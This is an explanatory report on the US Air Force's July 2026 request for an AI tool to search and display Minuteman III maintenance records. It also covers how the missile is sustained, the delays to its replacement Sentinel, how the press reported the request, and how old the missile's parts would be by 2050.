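# The US Air Force's search for an AI tool to help maintain its Minuteman III nuclear missiles

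## What is Minuteman III, and what does keeping it ready involve?

The LGM-30G Minuteman III is the United States' land-based intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM). Each missile sits in an underground silo, carries a nuclear warhead and has a range of more than 6,000 miles. Minuteman III, missile submarines and bombers make up the "triad" of American nuclear forces. The Air Force first deployed the missile in 1970 and planned to use it for ten years, according to *ICBM Modernization* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Several programs have extended its life since then. Its replacement, Sentinel, is behind schedule, and the Air Force is studying whether Minuteman III could serve until 2050.

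A weapon that old needs constant repair, and every repair produces records, which are now spread across about 60 disconnected data systems. On 24 July 2026 the Air Force asked industry whether an AI tool could search those records and display them together. The notice does not commit it to buy anything. How hard the task would be depends on the weapon's parts, who works on them and what those people write down.

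### The missile and its silos

The missile is just under 60 feet long and weighs 79,432 pounds. Most of it is three stacked rocket motors that burn in turn. Air Force Global Strike Command's official fact sheet, *LGM-30G Minuteman III*, lists 203,158 pounds of thrust for the first motor, 35,086 pounds for the third, and a speed of about 15,000 miles per hour when the third burns out. All three burn solid propellant stored inside their casings, so the missile doesn't need to be fueled before launch. The liquid-fueled ICBMs that preceded Minuteman reacted more slowly.

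The guidance set sits above the motors. Its instruments measure the missile's movements, and a computer uses the measurements to locate and steer the missile without any outside signal, a method called inertial guidance. The reentry system, at the top, can hold up to three warheads, each inside a reentry vehicle that protects it as it falls back through the atmosphere.

The manufacturers stopped building Minuteman III in December 1978, so the Air Force cannot order a new missile when an old one wears out. It has to repair what it has, draw on stock, or find someone to make a substitute part.

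The weapon system also includes the missiles' silos and the underground centers that control them. Each silo, which the Air Force calls a "launch facility," has no crew and holds one missile and the equipment that keeps it ready to launch. Hardened cables connect the silo to a launch control center, where two officers are on duty around the clock. Each center controls ten silos. The 450 silos and 45 launch control centers are spread across five states and divided equally among three missile wings: the 90th at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming, the 341st at Malmstrom in Montana and the 91st at Minot in North Dakota. Four more silos, for test launches, are at Vandenberg Space Force Base in California. The Air Force has replaced some components, but most of the basic infrastructure is original, according to the Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center's *Minuteman III (LGM-30G)*.

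### 400 missiles, one warhead each

The force is usually described as 400 missiles with one warhead each. That description dates from New START, the treaty in which the United States and Russia capped their deployed strategic weapons. Before the treaty took effect, the Air Force had 450 missiles in silos. It removed 50 and kept the empty silos, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. New START expired in early February 2026, and no agreement has followed it.

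Global Strike Command still gave the figure of 400 when it last updated its fact sheet in April 2026, after the treaty had ended. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *LGM-30 Minuteman III* lists 397 deployed missiles and 261 non-deployed ones. The difference from 400 probably reflects missiles that were out of their silos for work on the day of the count. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* estimates that refilling the 50 empty silos would likely take several years.

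The figure of one warhead per missile is less settled. GAO recorded it as of January 2025, and the Federation of American Scientists still counted one per missile after the treaty had lapsed, while noting that about half of the missiles could carry three. TWZ's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads*, which appeared soon after the expiry, also gave one per missile. A Global Strike Command spokesperson told TWZ that the command has the capability and training to add warheads if the president directs it, but would not comment on the force's current posture. In May 2026 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) named the United States among the countries that had decided to increase their nuclear arsenals. One warhead per missile is best read as a figure for spring 2026, and the public might not learn promptly of a change.

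The number of silos is also changing. Tolman (2026) reported in *New Sentinel missile system will bring major changes to F.E. Warren* that in April 2025 Global Strike Command handed one empty silo near F.E. Warren to the task force that prepares sites for Sentinel, and that by September 2026 the Air Force had started dismantling parts of the Minuteman III system. Units must still maintain an empty silo until it passes to the construction contractor. The U.S. Air Force's *Missile Maintenance Management* (2024), the manual that governs this work, requires them to maintain every silo to the same standard whether or not it holds a missile, so they have closer to 450 silos to maintain than 400.

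### Who operates, repairs and supplies it

The military calls all the work that keeps a weapon system usable *sustainment*. Besides inspection and repair, this includes supplying spare parts, engineering and testing, which different organizations handle for Minuteman III.

U.S. Strategic Command, which is responsible for nuclear operations, sets the requirements the missile force must meet. Air Force Global Strike Command supplies the force and oversees its three wings through a subordinate headquarters, the 20th Air Force. Each wing has a maintenance group, a security group and an operations group, whose officers staff the launch control centers. Officials told GAO that it takes about six years to train a missile maintainer fully.

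The program office at Hill Air Force Base in Utah, part of the Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center, handles engineering and supply. It manages the system's design, spare parts, storage, transport and modifications, along with repairs that the missile wings can't do themselves. In August 2024 the Air Force put the office under the same directorate as the Sentinel program, so one executive is now responsible for both missiles.

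The 583rd Missile Maintenance Squadron sits between the wings and the program office and has no active-duty members. Its 196 civilians work at five bases, and it is the only squadron authorized to do depot-level maintenance inside Minuteman III facilities, its director told Jeney (2026), in *583rd Missile Maintenance Squadron refurbishes Minot AFB missile suspension system*. Depot-level maintenance is work that needs industrial facilities, special tools or unusually experienced people. Most military equipment is sent to a factory-like depot for this work, but silos can't be moved, so the depot workers go to them.

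The Defense Logistics Agency, which buys and stores parts for the armed forces, delivers some of what these teams need. Its staff in Ogden, Utah, put together a package of almost 300 parts for 23 maintenance tasks, so that everything for a job would reach the site together and mechanics would not have to wait for missing pieces.

Companies do much of the rest. Boeing has been the only company repairing the guidance sets since 1996, and in 2021 it announced a further contract for this work, worth $1.6 billion over 18 years (ASDNews, 2021). BAE Systems, the integration contractor since 2013, helps the program office keep the system's many parts working together. It lists "configuration, data, and logistics management" among its services, so it does some of the record-keeping.

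At least part of this work is about to change hands. BAE's contract ends in July 2027, and the Air Force decided to split the work into separate orders, one for systems engineering and integration and another for program support, according to Washington Technology's *Air Force charts new path to recompete nuclear missile support work* (2026). It also planned a separate competition for information technology support, including data storage. On 30 November 2026 Amentum won an ICBM support order worth $5.24 billion that runs to June 2035, according to Morningstar's *Amentum Services Awarded $5.24 Billion Air Force Contract* (2026). *Amentum wins up to $5.24bn US Air Force ICBM support contract* (Singsit, 2026) describes the work as systems engineering and integration support, which matches the first planned order, so Amentum is probably taking over some of what BAE does now.

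### A guidance set goes to the depot and back

The first record of a repair, such as fixing a faulty guidance set in a missile, is usually a *work order*, which identifies the site, describes the fault and later shows what the team did. Maintainers find many faults before anything fails. The Air Force manual combines inspections at fixed intervals with a practice called "Find and Fix", in which qualified maintainers look for defects whenever they are on a site and repair what they can.

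Units have to take the missile off alert for serious work. Under the manual, they should schedule this, where practical, together with other jobs that need the same downtime. The launch crew in the control center remains in command of the silo throughout. Once the maintenance team has entered the silo and locked the safety control switch with a pin, the team chief becomes responsible for the safe operation of the missile. Either the launch crew or the team chief can stop the job.

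The team swaps the guidance set rather than taking it apart in the silo. The Air Force has always maintained Minuteman by "remove and replace", which means taking out the faulty unit, putting in a working one and repairing the first somewhere else. Each swap involves two serial numbers, one for the set removed and one for the set installed, and somebody has to enter both against the right missile and silo. A photograph published by Minot Air Force Base shows the next step, with a team preparing to unload a guidance set from its transporter and put it in a vault on the base.

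The faulty guidance set goes from the base to Boeing's repair center in Heath, Ohio. An Air Force notice reproduced in SAM Daily (2020) lists the steps: disassembly, refurbishment, measurement and testing, then reassembly, until the set is fit for "strategic alert". This stage produces *test results* and relies on engineering *drawings*, which define what the set should contain. The version matters a good deal for this component because it combines older and newer hardware. Boeing (2009) announced that it had delivered the last of the upgraded sets, which have new electronics in place of the 1970s originals. The upgrade replaced the computer and the software but kept the existing gyroscope-stabilized platform, so a set's delivery date does not reliably indicate the age of its parts.

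The depot may also need a part that is no longer made because its manufacturer has dropped the product or gone out of business, a problem engineers call *obsolescence*. The Air Force can then search for old stock, salvage the part from another unit or approve a substitute, which requires a change to the drawing. Air Force officials told GAO in 2019 that parts obsolescence was already a problem for Minuteman III. Officials also say they cannot predict the future condition of some parts, including small electronic components in the ground equipment such as diodes, resistors and capacitors.

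After repair, the set returns to the pool of spares and someone makes a *stock entry*. Boeing (2014) said its work was meant to keep the Air Force supplied with spare sets, including some for flight tests and for tests of resistance to nuclear effects. A repaired set does not have to return to the silo it came from. After a few repairs, the history of one guidance set may be spread across several silos, perhaps more than one wing, and a depot in Ohio, linked by the set's serial number.

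The 583rd usually repairs silo equipment on site. In 2026, however, the squadron removed the suspension system, the structure that supports the missile in its silo, from a site near Minot and sent it to Vandenberg for a complete overhaul. It was the first suspension system from an operational site at Minot to be sent there for overhaul, and by 18 August it was back at a launch facility.

A memorandum that Air Force Global Strike Command (2026) sent to the wings in April shows how the records of such journeys come to be scattered. Whenever a missile's lower stages arrive or move, maintainers must record their serial number, status and location in two systems, MIS and TICMS. Supplies of small parts for traveling teams are recorded in a third, DMS, and equipment accounts are in a fourth, the Enterprise Logistics Management System. Lists of essential equipment are on a website called NMC2, and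 the command orders staff to make sure the quantities there match those in the logistics system. People therefore reconcile these records by hand or by rule, and the command expects mismatches. Staff have up to 30 days from the start of an inventory to enter the resulting corrections, so the stock figures can be wrong for a few weeks without anybody having broken a rule.

An engineer who wants to know whether a fault has occurred before in the same version of a part needs to see the work order, serial number, test result and drawing together. The wing creates the work order and records the serial number, the depot produces the test result, and the program office or a contractor keeps the drawing.

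### Restricted records, language models and agents

Not everyone who needs these records may see all of them. *Controlled unclassified information* is unclassified government information that officials may share only under set rules. *Secret* information is classified because its release could seriously damage national security, and a reader needs a clearance and a reason to see it. GAO lists the plan for converting F.E. Warren to Sentinel as controlled unclassified information and the general transition strategy as secret. The Air Force's missile maintenance manual is open to anyone.

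A *language model* is an AI system that has learned from large amounts of text and can answer questions, summarize documents and write computer code, including queries that retrieve database records. It has no access to the history of a particular guidance set unless it is connected to the Air Force's records. An *agent* is a language model that can take steps by itself to finish a task. To answer the engineer's question about the recurring fault, an agent could search one database for the serial number, use the result to look up the test history in another, and continue until it found an answer or had nowhere else to search.

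## What did the Air Force ask for, and what has come of it?

The Air Force published its request, "MMIII Data Aggregation and Visualization" (number FA820727RRFI1), on 24 July 2026. It wanted to find companies that could design, build, test and install an AI tool for searching and displaying the Minuteman III program's technical data. The notice came with a performance work statement, which describes what a contractor would have to deliver.

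Most public information about the request comes from two accounts. Breaking Defense's *Air Force seeks AI tool to help manage Minuteman III ICBM sustainment* quotes several of the requirements. GovDash's *MMIII Data Aggregation and Visualization Request for Information (RFI)*, an entry on a commercial website for government contractors, summarizes the official listing. Breaking Defense attributes all its quotations to "the notice", but some of the more detailed requirements may come from the attached work statement.

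### The requirements

The Air Force counts "approximately 60 disparate and disconnected systems" that hold important data about the missile. They range from local hard drives to shared networks, so a "system" could be a large database with its own administrators or a set of files on one engineer's computer. Neither account lists all 60, but they may include the inventory systems that maintainers at the missile wings fill in, such as MIS and TICMS.

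The program has no central way to govern these sources. In data management, *governance* means deciding what each item is called, who may see or change it, and which copy counts when two disagree. Without it, staff have to gather and compare the records themselves, so some tasks take many hours. Breaking Defense gives the example of assessing when parts may need replacing.

The Air Force wants a "single, unified interface" that brings together design drawings, maintenance data and other records. An engineer investigating a faulty guidance set could then see its drawing and repair history on one screen. The Air Force acknowledges in the notice that earlier attempts to build a central digital system for the missile failed.

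GovDash's summary also mentions "advanced data query and assessment capabilities". A query finds records, but "assessment" could range from flagging a missing serial number or conflicting entries to estimating how much longer a part will last, which is an engineering judgment and much harder to check. It is unclear from the public accounts which the Air Force has in mind.

The Air Force wanted the tool to collate data in "near-real time", but neither account gives a figure in minutes or hours. Even a tool that refreshed every minute could show month-old stock figures, because the missile wings have 30 days to correct an inventory. The tool could read files on a local hard drive only while that computer was switched on and connected, unless somebody copied them elsewhere first.

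The Air Force also expects the tool to cut manual compilation by a "measurable amount". It would negotiate that amount with the successful contractor, so it has not published a target. To measure a saving, it would need to know how long the same tasks take now, such as how many hours an engineer spends assembling the history of one part. Neither account mentions such a baseline. If the Air Force settles the figure only after it has picked a company, it also can't compare bidders on how much work they promise to save.

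The initial phase would cover only controlled unclassified information, and the Air Force might later extend the tool to data classified as secret. The military keeps secret data on separate networks, so the contractor would need to install and approve the tool again there, using staff with clearances. Until then, an engineer whose question depended on a secret record would get an incomplete answer, ideally with a warning that it was incomplete.

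GovDash lists no contract value. It files the notice under custom computer programming, which suggests that the Air Force expected to pay for development work, not just license a finished product. The work would take place at Hill Air Force Base, where the program office is, and the Air Force did not reserve it for small businesses. Neither account mentions how accurate the tool must be, although accuracy may matter more than speed in a maintenance tool.

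### What a request for information commits anyone to

A *request for information* is market research that the Air Force uses to find out which companies could do a job, and how, before it decides whether to buy. According to GovDash, the notice is not a request for proposals and does not imply a contract or funding. The Air Force will not answer companies that ask for a formal solicitation, and it is supplying no technical data beyond the performance work statement. Companies therefore have to reply without inspecting any of the 60 systems, and base any cost or schedule they suggest on the Air Force's description of them.

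Companies take on no obligation either. *Intel Apps Request For Information (RFI)*, a federal notice about weather software, has typical terms. Contractors do not have to respond, the government will not pay the cost of responding, and the notice does not authorize anyone to start work.

Before awarding a contract, the program office would normally use the replies to judge whether the tool is feasible and how many companies could supply it. It might then revise the work statement and meet potential bidders. The contracting office behind the AI request held an industry day for a larger ICBM support effort and, in September 2025, published its answers to companies' questions, as listed in SAM Daily's *ICBM Development, Operations, and Sustainment (IDOS) Effort OCI Question and Industry Day* (2025). "OCI" stands for organizational conflict of interest, which arises, for instance, when a company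 helps write requirements and then bids to meet them. Such a conflict could also arise with the AI tool, because contractors already manage some of the missile's data.

The office would next announce the planned purchase in a short public notice called a synopsis, which does not always lead to an open competition. In a January 2025 synopsis reproduced by SAM Daily, the office said it would negotiate only with BAE Systems, because hiring anyone else would duplicate costs that competition was unlikely to recover. Even that synopsis did not commit the government to buy.

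A request for proposals would follow, with a final work statement and the criteria for choosing a winner. Companies would submit priced offers, and the office would evaluate them and award a contract. A losing bidder could then file a protest with GAO, and the protest can delay the start of work.

The office could also take a shorter route by adding the tool to an existing contract or including it in the separate competition for information technology support that the Air Force was already planning. Either would make the purchase harder for outsiders to spot, since the tool might be one of many tasks in a much larger order.

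The notice's number begins with FA8207, the code of the contracting office, and the next two digits normally give the fiscal year. Those digits are 27, although the Air Force published the notice in fiscal year 2026. The office may therefore have expected to make any purchase after fiscal year 2027 began on 1 October 2026.

### 10 August or 8 October?

Breaking Defense reported that replies were due on 10 August, the day its article appeared. GovDash gives the deadline as 8 October 2026. The Air Force may have extended the deadline, but a formatting error is more likely. Americans write 10 August as 8/10, which software that expects the day first would read as 8 October. GovDash's text appears to be an automatic summary, so such an error could easily go unnoticed.

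The earlier date also fits the Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center's other notices better. In May 2026 the center asked companies how to keep the Minuteman III guidance system working through 2050, and it closed the call after ten days, according to SamSearch's *MINUTEMAN III (MMIII) GUIDANCE STUDY DATA CALL* (2026). The September 2025 notice about ICBM support gave companies two weeks to respond. A 10 August deadline gave companies 17 days to reply to the AI request, whereas 8 October would have given them 76.

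*Minute III (MMIII) Weapon System Convoy Communication System Request for Information (RFI)* (2023) had a longer response period, from 7 June to a final deadline of 31 July. SAM.gov, the government's contracting website, labels that deadline an "Updated Response Date", and it should have used the same label if the AI request had been extended. Neither Breaking Defense nor GovDash mentions an extension.

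TechRadar's *Why the US Air Force wants AI to help manage its aging* still described the notice as "active" on 16 August, but this is weak evidence of an extension because the article is based on Breaking Defense's, which had used the same word six days earlier. The deadline was probably 10 August throughout, and both dates have now passed.

### No known purchase by December 2026

No solicitation or award for the tool had turned up by early December 2026, nor had any announcement that the Air Force had dropped the idea. This is weak evidence about its intentions, because less than four months had passed since 10 August and an office that decides against a purchase does not always announce it. The press could also have missed a notice that appeared only on SAM.gov. Such a notice might not carry the same number. The May call about the guidance system, for example, reposted an earlier notice,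 and the center told companies to refer to the new one in their replies.

The closest later award is Amentum's ICBM support order of 30 November. Morningstar describes the work as "missile development support services" and reports that two companies made offers. Its report does not mention an AI tool, so there is no good reason to treat the order as the outcome of the July request. If Amentum takes over BAE's role in managing the missile's data, however, whoever builds the tool will probably need its cooperation.

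A $31 million contract with the company Air, formerly Govini, is also separate. The Pentagon awarded it before the notice appeared, and it concerns the ICBM supply chain.

### How the press described the request

Breaking Defense reported that the Air Force was looking for an AI "agent", and TechRadar repeated the word. GovDash's summary has "Artificial Intelligence (AI) powered software tool". *美国空军正寻找一种AI工具来管理“民兵-3”洲际弹道导弹的维护工作* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes the notice's statement of purpose in Chinese translation, where the phrase is "AI software tool". The two versions also agree closely on the rest of the passage, so "tool" is very probably the Air Force's own term. Breaking Defense does not put "agent" in quotation marks, so the reporter may have chosen the word or taken it from the performance work statement.

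The choice between "AI-powered tool" and "agent" affects what a company would have to build. An AI-powered tool could be a search page on which a language model turns an engineer's question into a database query. An agent would also decide which source to search next. The requirements made public so far would allow either, so readers who have seen only the word "agent" may imagine more independence than the Air Force asked for.

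Accounts of AI's role in launching the missiles differed more. Breaking Defense reported that the notice does not give AI any role in launching or operating the missiles and, separately, that officials maintain that such decisions belong to humans. It did not name the officials or present their view as a comment on this tool. TechRadar combined the two points under a subheading saying that officials "stress that AI will play no role in launching the missiles". The Ukrainian site InternetUA had already gone further. Its *400 ядерних ракет мають бути готові до запуску в будь-який момент* (2026), published on 12 August and drawing on a Romanian site, said that official documents emphasize that all launch decisions will remain with people.

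Within two days, a reporter's remark that the notice didn't mention launch decisions was being presented as a written government assurance. The assurance may match official policy, but neither Breaking Defense nor GovDash attributes it to the notice. The Air Force would have little reason to discuss launch decisions in a notice about maintenance data.

Other details changed too. *The US will entrust artificial intelligence with the maintenance of nuclear missiles*, published by another Ukrainian outlet, dev.ua, cited Defense Express, which had relied on Breaking Defense. The table compares the dev.ua and Sputnik versions with the two accounts closest to the notice.

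| Point | Closest accounts of the notice | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Number of sources | Approximately 60 (Breaking Defense) | More than 60 (dev.ua) |
| Earlier attempts | Failed "due to a range of challenges" (Breaking Defense) | Failed with "traditional software methods" (dev.ua) |
| Secret data | The Air Force could add it later (Breaking Defense) | The AI will get permission after successful testing (dev.ua) |
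| Next step | Market research, with no commitment to buy (GovDash) | The Air Force will announce a tender (dev.ua) |
| Expected benefit | Less manual compilation of data (Breaking Defense) | Lower maintenance costs (Sputnik) |

Most of these changes make the project sound more certain or more ambitious. dev.ua's headline is the most misleading, because the Air Force described a tool for finding and displaying records. Maintainers would still inspect the missiles, replace their parts and sign for the work. The claim about "traditional software methods" also matters because it implies that AI supplies what the earlier projects lacked. Breaking Defense doesn't quote the Air Force saying that.

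### The Pentagon's wider adoption of AI

The request is a small part of the Defense Department's much larger effort to adopt AI. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has promoted AI tools throughout the department, which was trying to recruit hundreds of software engineers in the summer of 2026, according to Breaking Defense. Some projects are much closer to combat than a maintenance database. In early August the Air Force announced that an onboard AI agent had directed the X-62 VISTA, a heavily modified F-16, in an interception, using readings from an infrared sensor.

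Other requests to industry followed the one for Minuteman III. The Pentagon was looking for AI to help identify space and missile threats (Peck, 2026, *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*). The Air Force wanted software that could analyze video from cameras on its tanker aircraft and give crews quick feedback after they refuel another plane (Peck, 2026, *US Air Force wants AI to assist aerial refueling*). As with the Minuteman tool, the refueling AI would help people review information about work they still do themselves.

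In August, the research organization RAND urged the Air Force to treat AI as a readiness issue in all critical career fields, not only for technical specialists, and recommended "just-in-time" training for officers and warrant officers (Stassis, 2026, *Air Force should regard AI as readiness issue across critical career fields*). For the Minuteman III tool, those who need training would include engineers and maintainers who know the missile well but may have little experience judging an AI system's answers.

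*The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that on 31 August the Pentagon made ChatGPT Mil, a military version of OpenAI's chatbot, available on GenAI.mil for work with controlled unclassified information. The first phase of the Minuteman III tool would cover the same category of information, so the Air Force no longer needs a special project to get a language model approved for it. An engineer with access could presumably ask ChatGPT Mil to summarize a maintenance report, but would still have to find the report first, because a general chatbot does not come connected to the missile program's hard drives and databases. Most of the work in the July request is making those connections.

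## Why might the missiles serve until 2050, and would they really be 80 years old?

The Air Force planned to use Minuteman III for ten years but may use it for 80, mainly because its replacement, Sentinel, is years late and will take many more years to install once it works. The first missiles entered service in 1970, so the weapon system as a whole would be 80 years old in 2050. However, the newest missiles would be about 72 years old, the electronics in some guidance sets only 41, and some silos possibly more than 80.

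### From 1980 to 2036 to 2050

A ten-year life would have ended in 1980, little more than a year after the manufacturers built the last missile. The Air Force kept the system going through what GAO calls "various service-life extension programs", which GAO does not name or date. In 2021 the Air Force told Congress that Minuteman III would reach the end of its service life in 2036. It planned to sustain the force through 2030 and then draw it down gradually before retiring it.

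The Air Force expected the stock of Minuteman IIIs to shrink and age-related failures to increase, and it set the schedule for their replacement, Sentinel, partly on that basis. When Sentinel was delayed, the Air Force had to postpone Minuteman III's retirement too, even though the old missiles had not improved.

Retiring the missiles in 2050 would be 14 years later than the previous date, but the Air Force has not fixed 2050 as the new retirement date. The summary page for GAO's 2025 findings refers to "25 more years", which also gives 2050 when counted from 2025.

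### The cost breach and the withdrawn approval

Sentinel involves much more than building a new missile. The Air Force must replace all of the more than 600 Minuteman III facilities, including silos and command bunkers, according to GAO's *Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Modernization Faces Critical Risks and Opportunities* (2026). The program began in September 2016 and entered development in September 2020. The Air Force plans to buy 659 missiles, 25 of them for development.

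In January 2024 the Air Force notified Congress that Sentinel had exceeded a legal limit on cost growth. Under the Nunn-McCurdy law, a weapon program is in "critical breach" when its cost per unit rises at least 25 percent above the baseline. The Air Force put Sentinel's growth at 37 percent, and later estimates are much higher. After a critical breach, the Pentagon must review the program and either end it or certify that it should continue.

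The Pentagon certified Sentinel in July 2024 but withdrew the program's "Milestone B" approval, the decision that allows a major weapon program to enter full development. It ordered the Air Force to restructure the program and recheck that every operational requirement was valid. Engineers kept working on the missile and its ground systems during the restructuring, but the program no longer had an approved cost or schedule.

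The Pentagon's review blamed an unrealistic delivery schedule and an "atrophied" ICBM industry. It found that the systems engineering, the work of making all the parts function together, was ineffective and left the basic design incomplete. Untested assumptions made that problem worse. The review also found the Air Force's management structure inadequate for a program of this size, cost and complexity.

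The Air Force had assumed that Sentinel could reuse much of the Minuteman infrastructure, including the silos, but analysis showed that much of it was too old or too expensive to upgrade, according to Hadley (2026), in *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos*. In spring 2025 officials decided to build new silos instead. They argued that digging out and refitting 450 old structures, no two quite alike, would be dangerous and that nobody could predict the cost.

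In September 2025, GAO reported that the Pentagon estimated the whole program would cost more than $140 billion. In February 2026, it reported an estimate of at least $141 billion and said the actual cost remained uncertain. The Pentagon's estimate appears to come from the 2024 review. If so, it predates the decision to build new silos, and the next estimate could be considerably higher or lower.

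### Where Sentinel stands in December 2026

Sentinel's next big step is to regain its development approval. In July 2024 officials said this could take 18 months, or until January 2026. The U.S. Air Force's *Delivering deterrence*, a statement of 17 February 2026, gave the end of the year as the target, and the program office has since given December. Aviation Week's *USAF Sentinel Design Matures And Tests Continue Ahead Of Key Decision* reported that the new cost figures were still not ready in September. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (July 2026), it will remain unclear whether the preliminary cost and schedule estimates are reliable until the approval settles them.

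In February 2026, GAO reported that the first flight had slipped about four years, to March 2028, and the Air Force announced a first launch for 2027. The two dates refer to different tests. The Air Force originally intended to make the first flight from a silo, but it now plans to launch the first five missiles from a pad above ground, beginning in 2027. The first silo launch, which is what "first flight" used to mean, has moved to the third quarter of fiscal year 2030 (April to June 2030).

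The new plan lets engineers see the missile fly sooner and correct faults earlier. But a launch from a pad cannot test whether the missile and its new silo work together. The first test of both is now about two years later than the March 2028 date, which leaves little time before the early 2030s, when the Air Force expects Sentinel to reach an initial capability.

Software could delay the program further. In February 2026 GAO found that progress was slower than expected and that program officials doubted whether the main contractor, Northrop Grumman, could finish the software in time. The Air Force and the company had not settled the software's design or how to measure its progress, and they were rewriting the delivery schedule.

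By July, GAO could report that about 18 percent of the code was complete. The total had hardly changed since late 2024 because the team had stopped to work out what the software needed to do. That may have been sensible, since code written to the wrong requirements has to be rewritten. But more code than the program expected must also pass nuclear certification, an additional set of checks for software in nuclear weapon systems. The program office told GAO that it was managing the software risk and that the requirements had improved.

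Air Force officials attribute Sentinel's troubles to construction and civil engineering rather than to the missile, and they can point to some progress with the hardware. The first-stage and second-stage motors passed full-scale qualification tests in 2025. The program has since stacked an inert missile upright (Stassis, 2026, *Sentinel ICBM achieves vertical stacking ahead of 2027 initial flight testing*). In October 2026 the Air Force flew the new reentry vehicle on a different rocket (Satam, 2026, *U.S. Air Force Tests Mk21A Reentry Vehicle for Sentinel ICBM*).

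However, GAO found that several of the missile's components had shown faults in ground tests, which might force changes to both design and production. Only four of the program's 15 critical technologies were mature. As of mid-October, the program had not yet held its critical design review, at which engineers check whether a design is ready to build and test.

The Air Force also intends to build 450 new silos to replace the existing ones. Most would be on land it already owns, but up to 120 could be on land it would have to buy, including up to 30 around F.E. Warren. It began a supplementary environmental review in October 2026 because the one it completed in 2023 assumed a different plan. In November it proposed buying land to expand the Minot field, possibly for new silos, according to Minot Daily News' *Air Force proposes expanding Minot ICBM missile field* (2026). It also planned to start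 building a prototype silo in Utah in February 2026 to test construction methods before using them in the missile fields.

### Why 2050, if Sentinel arrives in the early 2030s?

An initial capability means only that the first part of the new force is ready. The Air Force would still have to replace the rest of the Minuteman III force in stages while keeping enough missiles on alert to meet U.S. Strategic Command's requirements.

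The Air Force's old plan was to begin converting silos in fiscal year 2025 and to retire Minuteman III in 2036, about 11 years later. At about that pace, a changeover that began in the early 2030s would finish in the early or middle 2040s. Work could start sooner if crews prepare sites before the first missiles are ready, but it could also go more slowly, since the Pentagon has already called Sentinel's delivery schedule unrealistic. Program officials expect to need Minuteman III test flights through 2045, which also suggests they do not expect Sentinel to take over completely before then. Based on these figures, 2050 would be a cautious planning date with a few years to spare, and some missiles would probably leave service well before it.

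Running two weapon systems at once will also take more people. Each maintainer will work on either Minuteman III or Sentinel, so Global Strike Command estimated that it would need 10 percent more maintainers at the peak in fiscal year 2029. It expected to need 19 percent more launch officers at their peak in fiscal year 2028. Those dates will probably move now that the changeover is late. The extra time could help, because maintainers take years to train.

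The command has also considered putting more warheads on the remaining Minuteman IIIs to make up for missiles that are out of service. In its 2020 transition strategy, it called this option desirable but said it would require a change in national policy.

### Whose judgment is it that 2050 is feasible?

GAO reported in September 2025 that the missile's program office had "concluded that operation of Minuteman III until 2050 is feasible", along with the risks that officials had described. Some news coverage wrongly implies that the congressional auditors reached this conclusion themselves. The program office knows the system better than anyone outside it, but it was judging a system that it manages.

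GAO examined how well the Air Force had planned the change from one missile to the other. Its auditors interviewed officials, read planning documents and compared those documents with accepted practice for managing large projects. The method they describe did not include testing motors or calculating how long a guidance set would last, so their work is not a second engineering opinion.

Program officials told GAO's auditors that the missile was performing well and that they had enough hardware to keep the required number on alert until 2050. They also said that prolonged operation would require an overhaul of specific subsystems. GAO went further elsewhere in its report, writing that entire subsystems would need to be replaced for the missile to keep meeting its operational requirements. "Feasible" therefore means that the Air Force believes the missile can reach 2050 if it makes major repairs.

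Officials also acknowledged uncertainties, including shortages of parts, the supply of missiles for test flights and the condition of electronics on the ground. The public cannot judge how serious these are, because GAO's public report is a reduced version of a classified one from April 2025. At the Pentagon's request, it leaves out a table of specific sustainment risks. The Pentagon's inspector general completed a separate evaluation of Minuteman III sustainment in September 2024, but that report is also secret.

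GAO criticized Global Strike Command for managing the risks of the transition through nine forums, each with its own documents, without an overall plan. It recommended that the Air Force develop such a plan, with a register of individual risks, and include the risks of sustaining Minuteman III. A risk register can record how likely each problem is, how much damage it would do and who is responsible for dealing with it.

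The Air Force accepted all six of GAO's recommendations. It set up a working group in June 2025 and aimed to finish the plan in 2026, but in February 2026 GAO said the plan was still missing. The staff who fill in the register will need to know which parts are failing and how many spares remain. Much of that information is probably in the 60 systems that the AI tool would search, so the tool could help with this work as well as with daily maintenance.

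### How old would the parts be?

Minuteman III as a type would be 80 years old in 2050, counting from 1970. Individual missiles have not necessarily been in silos since then, and the Air Force has replaced parts of the system at different times. The table shows what the known dates imply for 2050.

| Part of the system | What dates it | Age in 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Minuteman III as a type | First deployment in 1970 | 80 |
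| Newest missiles, as first built | End of production in December 1978 | About 72 |
| Rocket motors | Original hardware dates from 1978 or earlier | About 72 or more; less for anything remade since |
| Guidance computer and electronics | Delivery of the last upgraded set in 2009 | 41 or more |
| Gyroscope-stabilized guidance platform | Kept from the older sets during the upgrade | More than the electronics; 70 to 80 if original |
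| Silos | Built "over 50 years ago", as of February 2026 | More than 74, and probably about 80 or more |
| Cables between silos and control centers | Most basic infrastructure is original | Probably close to the silos; less where replaced |
| Electronics on the ground | Replaced in part since 1970 | From nearly new to about 80 |

The 80-year claim fits the silos best. Hadley reported that in spring 2025 an Air Force spokesperson called them "55-year-old silos", which would make them 80 in 2050. The spokesperson may have been counting from 1970, when the missile first entered service. Each silo had to be finished before it could hold a missile, so the oldest could pass 80 before 2050.

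A solid-fuel motor consists of a casing and the propellant inside it, and the two can differ in age. A contractor can remove the old propellant and cast a new charge in the same casing. The motor then has a casing from the 1970s and much younger fuel. An engineer could tell little about how it will burn from a single age for the whole motor, and so would want the dates of both parts.

The guidance sets also contain parts of different ages, because the upgrade that ended in 2009 replaced the electronics but kept the old gyroscope platforms. The electronics in the last upgraded set would be 41 years old in 2050, and those in sets delivered earlier would be somewhat older. Repairs since the upgrade may have replaced parts of both the electronics and the platforms.

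In 2050, "80 years old" would therefore be right for Minuteman III's design, roughly right for most of its silos and wrong for much of its electronics. But even 41 years is a long time for a computer, and more than four times the life the Air Force first planned for the whole weapon. To maintain the missiles, engineers need the age of each particular part, which they have to work out from its serial number and repair history.

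### The request about the guidance system

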